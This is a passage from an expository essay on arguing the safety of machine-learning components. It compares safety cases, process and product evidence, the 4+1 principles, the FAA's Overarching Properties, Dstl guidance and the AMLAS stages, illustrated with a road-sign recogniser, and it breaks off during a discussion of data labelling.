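# Arguing that an AI development process is credible enough for safety assurance

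## What a developer must show when behaviour is learned

Safety assurance is the part of engineering concerned with showing that people have good reason to believe a system is safe. Aviation, rail, nuclear power and defence all practise some form of it. An aircraft maker, for example, must convince a certification authority that its flight-control software works, using reasons and evidence that an outsider can inspect. For conventional software, the argument relies heavily on documents. One person writes down what the program must do, another writes code to do it, and a reviewer compares the two. Machine learning removes much of this written record. A program that has learned to recognise pedestrians from a million photographs contains no written rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so its developer often relies on the development process as evidence, meaning the care with which the team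 gathered data, trained the program and tested it. Engineers disagree about how convincing such an argument can be.

Assurance here means justified confidence, backed by argument and evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), states that assurance is less than a guarantee and that the amount a system needs depends on the risk it poses. A fleet of transatlantic airliners that will fly for decades needs much more assurance than a few machines that will be used briefly and would do little harm if they failed.

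### The parts of a safety case

Take a car with a camera and a program that reads road signs and passes the result to whatever controls the car's speed. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and one hazard here is that the car drives straight through a junction where it should have stopped. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe the usual sequence from that point. Engineers record the hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, write safety requirements that would bring the risk down, and allocate those requirements to particular components. A safety requirement states what a component must or must not do so that the hazard stays under control. For the sign recogniser it might read: on UK public roads, by day or night, the recogniser misreads fewer than one stop sign in a thousand. (The figure is only an illustration. A real one would depend on what else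 in the car could catch the mistake.)

The developer then has to persuade somebody that the recogniser meets the requirement, usually with a safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, define this as documented evidence that makes a sound and persuasive case that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for a recogniser on British roads therefore does not cover the same recogniser in Germany.

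Bishop and colleagues build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments, adapting the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of practical reasoning. In the example, the claim is that the recogniser misreads fewer than one UK stop sign in a thousand. The evidence is the record of a test in which it read 3,000 photographs of stop signs, none of them used in training, without an error. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and part of it is arithmetic. If the true error rate were one in a thousand, the probability of 3,000 correct readings in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the test gives roughly 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower.

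The rest of the argument is harder to quantify. The calculation holds only if the photographs are a fair and independent sample of the stop signs the car will meet, their labels are right, and the version tested is the version that goes into the car. Each of these conditions becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, so a real safety case becomes a tree of claims, which engineers often draw in Goal Structuring Notation or a similar diagram language. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain, so a reader has to judge whether the support is enough. Dstl adds that developers should look for evidence against their own case, and that a team which finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

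### Process evidence and product evidence

Product evidence concerns the finished item. It includes the photograph test, analysis of the software, and records from its service on the road. Process evidence concerns how a team made the item: how it checked the labels, which tools it used, who reviewed the work, and how it tracked versions. Dstl makes much the same distinction. It also counts a supplier's track record and professional accreditation as process evidence, though only to a limited degree.

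According to Dstl, an assurance case generally contains both product and process evidence. The reason is that each kind leaves something out. Product evidence bears directly on behaviour, but practical testing can't establish very low failure rates. Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one in a thousand to one in ten thousand per hour, while the most critical civil aircraft software corresponds to a rate of one in a billion per flying hour. Butler and Finelli estimated in 1991 that a test would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to establish such a rate.

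Standards bodies responded to that gap by setting requirements for the development process. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and DO-178B, long the main standard for aircraft software, both grade software by how much harm its failure could do and require more rigorous development at higher grades. These grades are called integrity levels, or "software levels" in DO-178B.

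Product evidence also depends on process evidence, because testers can do their work badly. Habli and colleagues discuss black-box testing, in which testers check a program's outputs without looking inside it. Before relying on the results, a reader would want to know whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether their test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether they ran the tests on the final code and the intended hardware. The same concerns apply to the 3,000 photographs. If the team that trained the recogniser also picked the test images, and threw out the blurred ones as unusable, the clean result is much weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

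### How conventional software earns trust

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a safety property that requires a plant to shut down when its temperature exceeds 500 degrees. A team building this function in conventional software would refine the property in steps. The software requirement might be to send a trip signal whenever any two temperature sensors read above the limit. A designer splits this into a routine that reads the sensors and a routine that compares the readings, and a programmer writes the comparison in a line or two of code. At each step, a reviewer can check the more detailed statement against the one before it, and anyone can trace the code back to the hazard. Much of the credibility of conventional development comes from this traceability.

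*Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2022) sorts the things that can go wrong into misunderstood requirements, missing behaviour and unexpected behaviour. Clear and complete requirements help prevent misunderstanding. It also helps to have one person write the tests and another the code, both working from the requirements, because if they read an ambiguous sentence differently, a test may fail and expose the ambiguity. Checking the program against each requirement should reveal missing behaviour.

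Behaviour that nobody asked for is hard to find because no requirement describes it, so no test checks for it. Engineers look for it by measuring structural coverage, using a tool to record which parts of the code execute while the requirement-based tests run. Branch coverage, for instance, is the share of the program's branches that the tests have taken, counting both outcomes of every "if". Suppose the tests exercise every requirement of the plant's shutdown function, but one branch has never run. The testers may have missed something, or an engineer may have left in a maintenance mode that suppresses the trip signal and can be detected only through that unexecuted branch.

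Ashmore and Sharp note that the method relies on the assumption that a program's different behaviours come mainly from the structure of its code rather than from its data. This assumption is fair for a plant shutdown routine.

### What training changes

A neural network is a long formula. In a sign recogniser, its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels in an image. The formula combines these, layer after layer, with a large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) and produces a probability for each possible answer, such as stop, give way, 30 or 50. The formula with its parameters filled in is the model. Programmers write the general form of the formula but don't choose the parameters.

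Training sets the network's parameters. A training program feeds the network photographs that people have labelled and compares the network's answers with the labels. A loss function turns each comparison into a number, which is larger when the answer is worse. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the sign is a stop sign, a network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection of photographs, usually many times.

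After training, the developers test the network on images they held back. A network can fit the quirks of its training images so closely that it does poorly on new ones, and developers can detect this only by testing on held-back images. Dstl likens testing on the training images to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. A good score on the held-back images gives confidence only about similar data.

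The safety requirement about stop signs enters this procedure indirectly, through the photographs the team collects and the labels people attach to them. Dstl therefore describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. The requirement also enters through the loss function. The logarithmic loss above depends only on the probability given to the right answer, so it penalises mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit no more than mistaking it for a give-way sign. Dstl uses a very similar example to argue that developers need a different kind of loss function when some errors are much worse than others. The choice of loss function may matter more to safety than anything in the network's source code, and reviewers could miss it in a conventional code review.

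Lennon and Ashmore (2017) point out in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* that developers could train the same generic neural network software to perform two very different functions. For example, it could learn to read road signs from labelled road signs, or to classify chest X-rays from labelled chest X-rays. A reviewer who read every line of the code could not tell which function it had been trained to perform. A reviewer of the plant shutdown software could trace requirements to their implementation and back, but when behaviour is learned, the trace no longer ends in anything a reviewer can read.

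Structural coverage is also less informative when behaviour is learned. The code of a typical network does the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture, so a single photograph can exercise almost all of it, and a coverage score near 100 per cent gives almost no information about unexpected behaviour. Failures are harder to fix too. An engineer can usually find and correct the faulty lines when a conventional program fails a test, but Dstl observes that it can be difficult to know how to change a learned algorithm that fails one.

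Teams tend to choose machine learning where they cannot write the missing specification. Ashmore and Sharp remark that if a complete, accurate and verifiable set of requirements were available, conventional development might be the better choice. For an object recogniser, they mostly recommend attention to data and tests: training images relevant to the task (German road signs are not suitable for UK roads), a wide enough range of weather and light, and performance measures that count dangerous confusions more heavily than trivial ones. Much of the evidence for these things is about how the team worked. A safety case for a learned system therefore tends to rely more on the development process, even though the old reasons for trusting that process have weakened.

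### Three claims about a process

"We followed a rigorous process" can mean several things, which developers and regulators often fail to distinguish. One is that the methods suit the job. For example, the road-sign team might require two people to label every photograph independently and a third to settle disagreements. The reason for the rule is that people make labelling mistakes and a second labeller catches many of them.

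Developers need separate evidence that the team followed the rule. Dstl says they must show that they used their processes, as well as that the processes are good. *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, by Hawkins and Kelly, has a table of what might undermine a set of test results, which lists a testing process that wasn't clearly defined separately from a defined process that wasn't followed. Audit logs can settle whether the team followed the rule. For example, they might show that a contractor working to a deadline skipped the second label on the night-time photographs.

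The remaining claim, that the process makes the behaviour trustworthy, does not follow from the other two. The team could have an excellent labelling rule and always follow it, and the recogniser could still fail on a stop sign half covered in snow because no photograph in the collection shows one. Habli and colleagues, writing about conventional software, describe a "large inductive gap" between an assured process and the integrity a safety function requires. DO-178B itself states that developing software to one of its levels does not assign the software a failure rate. Even though the field has no consensus on the standards, some practitioners still treat compliance with one as sufficient grounds for confidence, as Kelly (2014) complains in *Software Certification*.

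Habli and colleagues still see a role for process evidence. They want a product argument to support the claim about behaviour, with process arguments attached to each item of evidence to show why a reader should trust it. This is a more modest role than supporting the claim about behaviour directly, and a sound labelling procedure is much better suited to it. Much of the disagreement over learned components depends on whether a developer is using process evidence to support the claim itself or to show that the other evidence can be trusted.

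There are three main views of what the developer should show. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, hold that a few principles, now usually called the 4+1 principles, stay constant across domains and projects and form the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. Others hold that each stage of development, from collecting data to deployment, needs its own argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists among recent assurance methods, takes this approach. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, argue that certifiers should judge the finished product by precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes, as they already do for baby walkers.

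## The case for a few basic principles

In 2013 an engineer writing safety-related software might have worked to DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways, ISO 26262 for cars, or the cross-sector IEC 61508. These standards differ in their vocabulary, concepts and recommended techniques. Hawkins and two colleagues at the University of York conceded that year that the situation could seem hopeless, but argued that the standards share a small number of aims. If they are right, an assessor already knows what the developer of an unfamiliar kind of software has to show, even if nobody has written a standard for it yet.

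Other groups have since drawn up short lists of their own. Anyone who defends such a list has to show that every item is needed and that nothing is missing. Past accidents are good evidence that the items are needed, but it is much harder to show that the list is complete.

### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues meant their list to help developers remember the larger purpose while working through the details, and to give certifiers in different industries a common reference. Developers would still have to comply with whichever standard applied.

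Developers should first write safety requirements that address each way the software could contribute to a hazard. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, received reports of "key bounce" in infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a set rate. The software read one keystroke as several, so a rate entered as 10 mL per hour could become 100. A general requirement that the pump handle inputs correctly gives a tester little to look for. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements that name the specific failure, and they expect developers to find such failures through hazard analysis. One technique is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

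The next principle is that developers must preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Deploying its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air could be catastrophic, so the high-level requirement was to keep them off until the aircraft was on the ground. Designers had to turn "on the ground" into something the software could measure. In simplified form, the spoilers needed either a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers needed the weight condition. The pilots expected a crosswind and touched down banked to the right, so only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the wet runway without reaching 72 knots. Neither condition was true, so the software kept both systems off, exactly as its detailed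 requirements specified. The aircraft hit an embankment and two of the 70 people on board died. To catch such errors, reviewers have to check at each level that the more detailed requirements still achieve the intent of the original ones in all real conditions.

The software must then satisfy its requirements. A probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander was a software error that shut down its descent engines too early. Testing had not adequately covered how the software handled momentary signals from the touchdown sensors. Developers can check software against its requirements through testing, expert review and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), usually in combination. Hawkins and colleagues decline to prescribe a mix, because the right one depends on how critical the software is, the stage of development and the technology.

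Developers must also identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. A Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur in 2005 had an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier. The software had correctly stopped using it and switched to a backup. But the designers had not made the software keep a record of the fault after a restart, so when the backup also failed, the software started using the broken accelerometer again. The crew faced false warnings and dangerous autopilot activity before they returned to Perth. To find such problems in advance, engineers have to work through how the software could fail and what each design decision might cause elsewhere.

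Under the "+1" principle, the more the software contributes to risk, the more confidence the developer needs that each of the other principles holds. If the Boeing 777's main flight computer failed, the crew could lose control of the aircraft and have no backup, so its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, by contrast, a separate hard-wired system can also protect the reactor, so the computerised system needs less evidence than it would alone.

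Process evidence still has a supporting role here, as a reason to trust a particular item of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues add that an assessor should also ask whether that type of evidence can support the claim at all. A companion paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013), explains how developers can use the principles as the basis for a safety argument.

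### The Overarching Properties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started work on a different list at an invitation-only workshop in December 2015. It wanted to streamline the approval of aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware. The group presented three "Overarching Properties" to the public in 2016, to reactions that ranged from fury to enthusiasm, and settled the present wording in April 2019. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the full text and explains it for NASA, though the document is not official guidance. The properties are:

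- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need. Those needs include anything that the safety assessment or the regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record specifies under foreseeable operating conditions, meaning all known normal and abnormal conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

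A forgotten maintenance mode that can suppress a plant's trip signal would violate innocuity, but a harmless leftover feature would not. The group allowed for extras because manufacturers often reuse existing components and need only some of their functions.

The group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" because engineers tend to ignore a written definition when they think they already know the term. Holloway adds that even the properties' labels carry no meaning and could just as well be Angie, Deanna and Trish.

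He argues for the approach with a thought experiment about a perfect oracle called Quinn, who refuses to tell a regulator whether a product is suitable for an aircraft but will say whether it has each of the three properties. Quinn also guarantees that any product with all three is suitable. If Quinn answers yes three times, the regulator can approve the product without knowing anything about how the developers built it or whether they were competent.

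Quinn doesn't exist in the real world, so a regulator needs reasons to believe that the three properties are enough and that this product has them. Holloway treats the claim that they are enough as an assumption nobody has conclusively demonstrated. He says that nobody can be certain a product has them except in impractically simple cases, and that regulators will still need insight into the development process. The full text therefore requires an applicant to define and follow a process for ensuring the properties.

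Process matters because people can't directly observe the three properties, none of which is about process. It would matter less if they had a better way of checking the product.

### Two lists from Dstl

Dstl addressed algorithms specifically in its 2021 guide, which is for general readers and much less formal than Holloway's document. The developer should understand what the system needs from the algorithm, relate those needs to the implementation, and show that the implementation is appropriate.

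The guide gives practical advice on each principle. Needs can be vague when a team uses AI on a poorly defined problem, so it may be easier to concentrate on safety and describe what must never happen. To relate the needs to the implementation, the developer should consider how they affect the choice of algorithm as well as the training data. Convolutional neural networks (often used on images) may suit one problem, and random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, may suit another. To show that the implementation is appropriate, the developer needs to test it enough and have confidence in the software toolkits. For the most critical algorithms, Dstl recommends that an independent team test with independent data.

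Dstl also distinguishes two sets of inputs for testers to consider. The input domain is everything the software can accept, most of which may be nonsense, such as an image of random dots. The operational domain is the part of the input domain that the algorithm should expect in use. It includes inputs from faulty equipment, such as a broken camera, and from attackers trying to fool the algorithm. A sign recogniser that has passed thousands of tests on clear photographs may never have been tested on either of these kinds of input.

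Ashmore and Sharp, who work at Dstl, approached the question in 2022 by asking what could go wrong, and identified the misunderstood requirements, missing behaviour and unexpected behaviour already described. They wanted a list that developers and regulators could use to structure a discussion when a technology was too new to have its own standard. They argue that waiting for established good practice leaves standards far behind the technology, while publishing early makes them change too often.

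They apply these three failures only to the program, meaning the software and its data. They have a separate list of eight topics for the substrate, which is whatever physically runs the program. It might be an ordinary processor, but their examples also include a quantum computer and a vessel of reacting chemicals.

### How the lists compare

The four lists overlap a good deal, as the table shows, although the matches are only approximate.

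| What the developer has to show | 4+1 principles (2013) | Overarching Properties (2019) | Three principles for algorithms (2021) | Three failures to exclude (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Requirements address the software's part in each hazard | Intent | Understand what the system needs | Misunderstood requirements, in part |
| More detailed requirements keep the original purpose | Preserve intent during breakdown | No separate property, but a supporting rule on intermediate levels | Relate the needs to the implementation | No separate item |
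| The product meets its requirements | Satisfy the requirements | Correctness | Show the implementation is appropriate | Missing behaviour |
| Anything extra is harmless | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Innocuity | No separate principle | Unexpected behaviour |
| Confidence matches the risk | The "+1" | In the supporting conditions | Elsewhere in the guide | No separate item |
| The hardware behaves as expected | No separate principle | Yes, the properties apply to hardware too | Elsewhere in the guide | A separate list of eight topics |

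Some of the apparent matches differ in substance. Ashmore and Sharp focus on whether the developer has understood what the user expects, and they state that they do not try to show that those expectations would produce a safe system. Hawkins and colleagues' list does cover this, because it starts from the hazards. A developer who built an infusion pump exactly as a careless customer requested could therefore satisfy Ashmore and Sharp but fail the first of the 4+1 principles.

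Innocuity is also narrower than the corresponding 4+1 principle, because it covers only parts of the product that the written record does not call for. The Boeing 777's accelerometer software was performing a function the aircraft needed. Under Holloway's scheme, its fault might therefore count as a failure of intent, since nobody had recorded what should happen after a restart. Both lists can account for the incident, but an investigator would look in different places depending on which one they used.

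Dstl's three principles don't cover unwanted extras. Its advice to describe what must never happen helps only with dangers somebody has already thought of. The principles also leave out hardware, but the guide discusses it separately and points out that the hardware in a finished product may represent numbers less precisely than the hardware used to train the algorithm. A team could therefore test one recogniser and put a slightly different one in the car.

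Hardware is easy to overlook. Ashmore and Sharp compared their topics with 19 objectives for machine learning from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional group, and their eight hardware topics matched only two of the objectives. None of the four core lists has a separate item for deliberate attacks either, though Dstl discusses them separately, as do Ashmore and Sharp.

Some of these omissions count little against the idea of a short list, because they are just a matter of scope. Hawkins and colleagues wrote about software, and a developer can assure the hardware separately. Omitting confidence is more serious, because without it a list doesn't show how much evidence is enough. The Overarching Properties handle confidence in their supporting text, which has eight definitions, six preconditions, two assumptions and eight constraints. Their list is short partly because so much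 of the content is in that text.

People who start from different material can also arrive at much longer lists. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes 20 precepts drawn from the assurance of human organisations, software and AI. Practitioners who evaluated the proposal at a workshop identified critical gaps in data governance, explainability and the way people work with autonomous systems. Defenders of a short list could reply that good data governance is a way of meeting the requirements and does not need its own principle. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes the number of principles depend heavily on how general each one is. A single principle, "the system shall be safe", would cover everything but would be too general to help anyone.

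### What a short list is good for

One argument for a short list is that it can still apply when the technology changes. Ashmore and Sharp tried theirs on some very unusual computers. The developer of a quantum computer that finds routes through a network could misunderstand whether the user wants any route or the shortest one. A chemical oscillator that can restart after a failure uses up its ingredients, so it can restart only a limited number of times, but the user might expect it to restart forever. These problems are recognisable as a misunderstood requirement and a missing behaviour, even though a chemical system has no source code to review. Ashmore and Sharp present the examples as illustrations, and say the topics need more detailed worked examples before they could become a formal recommendation.

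The same authors doubt that the 4+1 principles suit new technologies as well. They think many people closely associate the principles with traditional software and its step-by-step breakdown of requirements, and that the principles' success has made them less suitable. Lennon and Ashmore had already considered in 2017 how to enhance the principles for software such as neural networks. If the principles need enhancing when the technology changes, it is hard to call them immutable. However, the difficulty comes mainly from the principle about breaking requirements down, and the Overarching Properties largely avoid it. Correctness requires the finished product to match the record of what it should do, and intermediate levels matter only if the developer uses them. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a GE Research report for the FAA, took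 the properties as the starting point for an approach to learned components.

A short list of principles also leaves room for different kinds of evidence. Under the Overarching Properties, one applicant could propose to follow DO-178C, while another with an unusual design could propose a different process and argue that it works just as well. A standard that prescribes particular tests can rule out a better method that its writers didn't know about. This flexibility matters for learned components, where structural coverage and line-by-line review are much less informative than they are for conventional software.

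The best argument for short lists of principles is that they expose gaps in longer documents. Hawkins and colleagues worry that engineers lose sight of the main objectives when they concentrate on ticking boxes, and they use their principles to examine DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. All three standards call for traceability, but they are weaker on explaining why it matters and on preserving the intent of a requirement. In the Warsaw case, an engineer could have linked the 12-ton condition to the requirement above it, passed the traceability check, and left the fault in place. The standards also contain little on analysing hazards that emerge during software design, because they treat safety analysis as a system-level job. Hawkins and colleagues could see these weaknesses because they had asked what the standards were for, whereas someone checking compliance clause by clause would have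 had no particular reason to notice them.

However, a short list of general properties leaves the applicant and the regulator to work out what counts as showing each one, whereas a checklist makes it fairly clear when the applicant has finished. The group behind the Overarching Properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 on this problem. It tried to write criteria for judging directly whether a product has the properties, and criteria for judging whether a proposed process would ensure that its products have them. According to Holloway, European case studies revealed deficiencies in both approaches. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a process in general terms, since these were specialists working on aviation, an industry with decades of experience in approving software.

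The group then turned to explicit arguments, in which each applicant explains why its own product has the properties. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to making and assessing these arguments. Holloway had warned in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether this approach would work, since the usual ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training to apply. A more recent NASA paper, *From Skepticism to Understanding*, lists five misconceptions about the properties, including that they are too abstract to be practical. Abstract properties can be practical if people know how to argue for them, but each applicant and each assessor must now do much of the work that a standards committee used to do once.

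### Whether the steps add up

Dstl claims that its three principles chain together. If an implementation is appropriate, and has an appropriate relationship to the system-level requirements, it "ought to do what the system needs". The reasoning is easier to test if we write it out in full:

1. Any algorithm that meets the requirements does what the system needs.
2. Any algorithm that behaves as the design intends meets the requirements.
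3. This algorithm behaves as the design intends.
4. Therefore, this algorithm does what the system needs.

The first three lines imply the fourth, but "appropriate" has a very strong meaning in this version. Line 3 is a claim about how the algorithm behaves on every input that matters, which is most of what the developer set out to show. The argument therefore divides the problem into parts without making the hardest part easier. (For a learned component, the "design" consists largely of training data, which often leave unclear what the component should do on an input unlike any of the examples.)

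Developers usually call an implementation appropriate in a weaker sense, meaning that they made sensible choices and the tests went well. Suppose the road-sign team writes a good requirement, chooses a convolutional network, trains it on British road signs with a reliable toolkit, and has an independent team test it on 3,000 new photographs. The recogniser makes no errors, and most engineers would call all of this appropriate. Now suppose that both teams' photographers avoided shooting into the sun, as photographers tend to, and that the recogniser misreads every stop sign with a low sun behind it. If one stop sign in 200 on real roads is lit that way, the error rate is at least five times the limit of one in a thousand, so the conclusion is false even though each principle holds in the weaker sense.

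Dstl could fairly reply that photographs without low sun were not appropriate. Its guide recommends covering different environmental conditions, so a careful team might have caught this gap. But Dstl could give the same reply after any failure. If "appropriate" means whatever turns out to produce the right behaviour, the principles can never be wrong, and developers can't use them to find out in advance whether a system will behave correctly. To be useful before deployment, "appropriate" needs a standard that people can check without knowing the outcome. Dstl acknowledges that deciding what the word means for a particular algorithm in a particular system is "still a big challenge".

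Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the first three lines, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent, since each line might fail in different circumstances. At 90 per cent each, it could be as low as 70 per cent. This affects any argument that depends on several claims, including a conventional safety case, but it is easy to forget when each step sounds obvious.

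Ruling out Ashmore and Sharp's three failures gives a tighter result. Let U be the behaviour the user expects, R the behaviour the developer takes the requirements to describe, and B what the program actually does. If nobody has misunderstood the requirements, R = U. If no behaviour is missing, everything in R is also in B, and if no behaviour is unexpected, everything in B is also in R. Then B = U, so the program does exactly what the user expects. For the program to be safe, U must also be safe, which they leave to a wider safety argument. Their list is complete for their narrow purpose, provided that somebody can establish the three conditions.

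Holloway makes a bolder claim for the Overarching Properties, which are supposed to be enough to justify approving a product for an aircraft. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but also a flaw that should prevent its approval. By 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway calls this suggestive but not proof.

This evidence may be weaker than it looks because intent is so broad. Suppose a critic describes a cockpit display that does everything in its specification but that pilots misread in an emergency. A defender can answer that the stakeholders needed a readable display, so the specification was incomplete and the product lacks intent. The same kind of answer works for almost any flaw that people can describe in advance, but not for flaws that nobody knows about. The properties assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they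 need, and correctness covers only known conditions, so a product could have all three properties and still crash because of something no one had foreseen. Holloway could answer that a regulator can't refuse approval because of a danger nobody knows about. That seems right, but it means that the properties are sufficient for a reasonable decision, which is a lower bar than safe behaviour.

Holloway also observes that nobody has demonstrated in the abstract that the current approach to aviation approval is sufficient. People trust it because of its long and impressive record, and he suggests that the Overarching Properties might not need conclusive proof either if they work in practice. Learned components, though, have much less of a record. Dstl noted in 2021 that traditional assurance relies on recognised good practice and consensus, which AI did not yet have, so developers had to argue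 each case separately.

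## The case for assuring each stage of development

A developer who has to argue each case separately can follow the component through its development and make an argument at each stage, with its own claim and evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, argue that the established methods for assuring software do not fit learned components, because conventional development has no equivalent of collecting data and training a model. A method for learned components therefore has to cover data collection and training explicitly.

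Their method is AMLAS, which the same University of York group first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each ending in a written argument. Two of the group, Hawkins and Habli, also wrote the 4+1 principles, so the two views are less opposed than they may look. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and it assumes that training finishes before the component goes into use. The 2025 version does not cover large language models.

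### The six stages

| Stage | What the team starts with | What it produces | What the argument must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the originals |
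| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | The data requirements make a satisfactory model possible, and the data meet them |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate, and the model passes the internal tests |
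| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and verification data | Verification results and a record of the methods | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw, and the verifiers were independent |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the system and its environment | Integration test results, and a log of expected errors or assumptions | The component still meets its safety requirements in the finished system, and will go on doing so in use |

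For each stage, AMLAS supplies an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the team to fill in. The top claim of the first pattern is that a named component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. The pattern also includes the assumption that the wider safety process identified those requirements correctly. AMLAS does not test that assumption, so a developer needs a separate safety case for the whole system.

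Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. In the scoping stage, the team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then considers how many stop signs the car will meet, how many video frames will show each one, and how much distance the car needs to stop. The example ends with three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, it must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. None of these refers to machine learning, so they would apply equally to a detector programmed by hand.

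The second stage turns them into requirements a team can measure on a model. AMLAS calls for at least two kinds, one for performance and one for robustness, meaning that performance holds up when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. In the example, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors combines the share of real signs the detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, across all the confidence thresholds the team could set for reporting a sign. The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 or above across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

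This translation can go wrong. A detector might find 90 per cent of stop signs without a single false alarm but be unable to find the other 10 per cent at any confidence level. Its average precision would be 0.90, so it would pass, yet it would miss twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. The Warsaw accident had the same kind of cause, a detailed requirement that no longer fulfilled the purpose of the higher-level requirement. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must justify the 0.90 by showing that all three original requirements hold, which it could not honestly do in this case. The argument for the second stage is useful because it requires the team to attempt that justification.

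The stages also play different parts in the argument. In the AMLAS diagrams, the claim that the model meets its requirements depends on the verification results. The arguments about data and learning attach to that claim at marked points, as reasons for trusting it. Hawkins and colleagues state in the original guidance that nobody can claim the data alone guarantee that the model will meet its safety requirements. AMLAS therefore gives process evidence the modest role that Habli and colleagues recommended for conventional software, and a team can't make up for poor test results with an excellent data stage.

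### Four properties of good data

The data stage largely replaces the written specification. The team first writes requirements for the data and explains why data that meet them would make a satisfactory model possible. It then collects the data and checks them against the requirements. AMLAS organises both steps around relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Relevant data match the conditions in which the component will work. For the stop-sign detector, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs used on UK roads. The team in the example has images taken in Germany with a different camera. To meet the first requirement, it shows that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance. To meet the second, it has to find and remove any signs that UK roads don't use. Hawkins and colleagues also mention medical scans taken outside a hospital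 by non-medical staff. Those scans are relevant only if the team can argue that neither the setting nor the operators' inexperience affects the images.

Completeness means that the data cover the whole range of conditions. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a recogniser for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the collection contains no 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, early in the morning. Most practical systems have too many combinations for a team to fill every gap, so the evidence is a record of the gaps with an explanation of why each one is tolerable. In the stop-sign example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It then needs a reason to believe that synthetic rain is enough like real rain.

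Accuracy mostly concerns labels. The team might require every box a labeller draws to contain the entire sign, including any part behind a branch. Its evidence could be the labellers' training records and a check on a random sample of boxes. Labelling matters a great deal even when experts do it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists labelled first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

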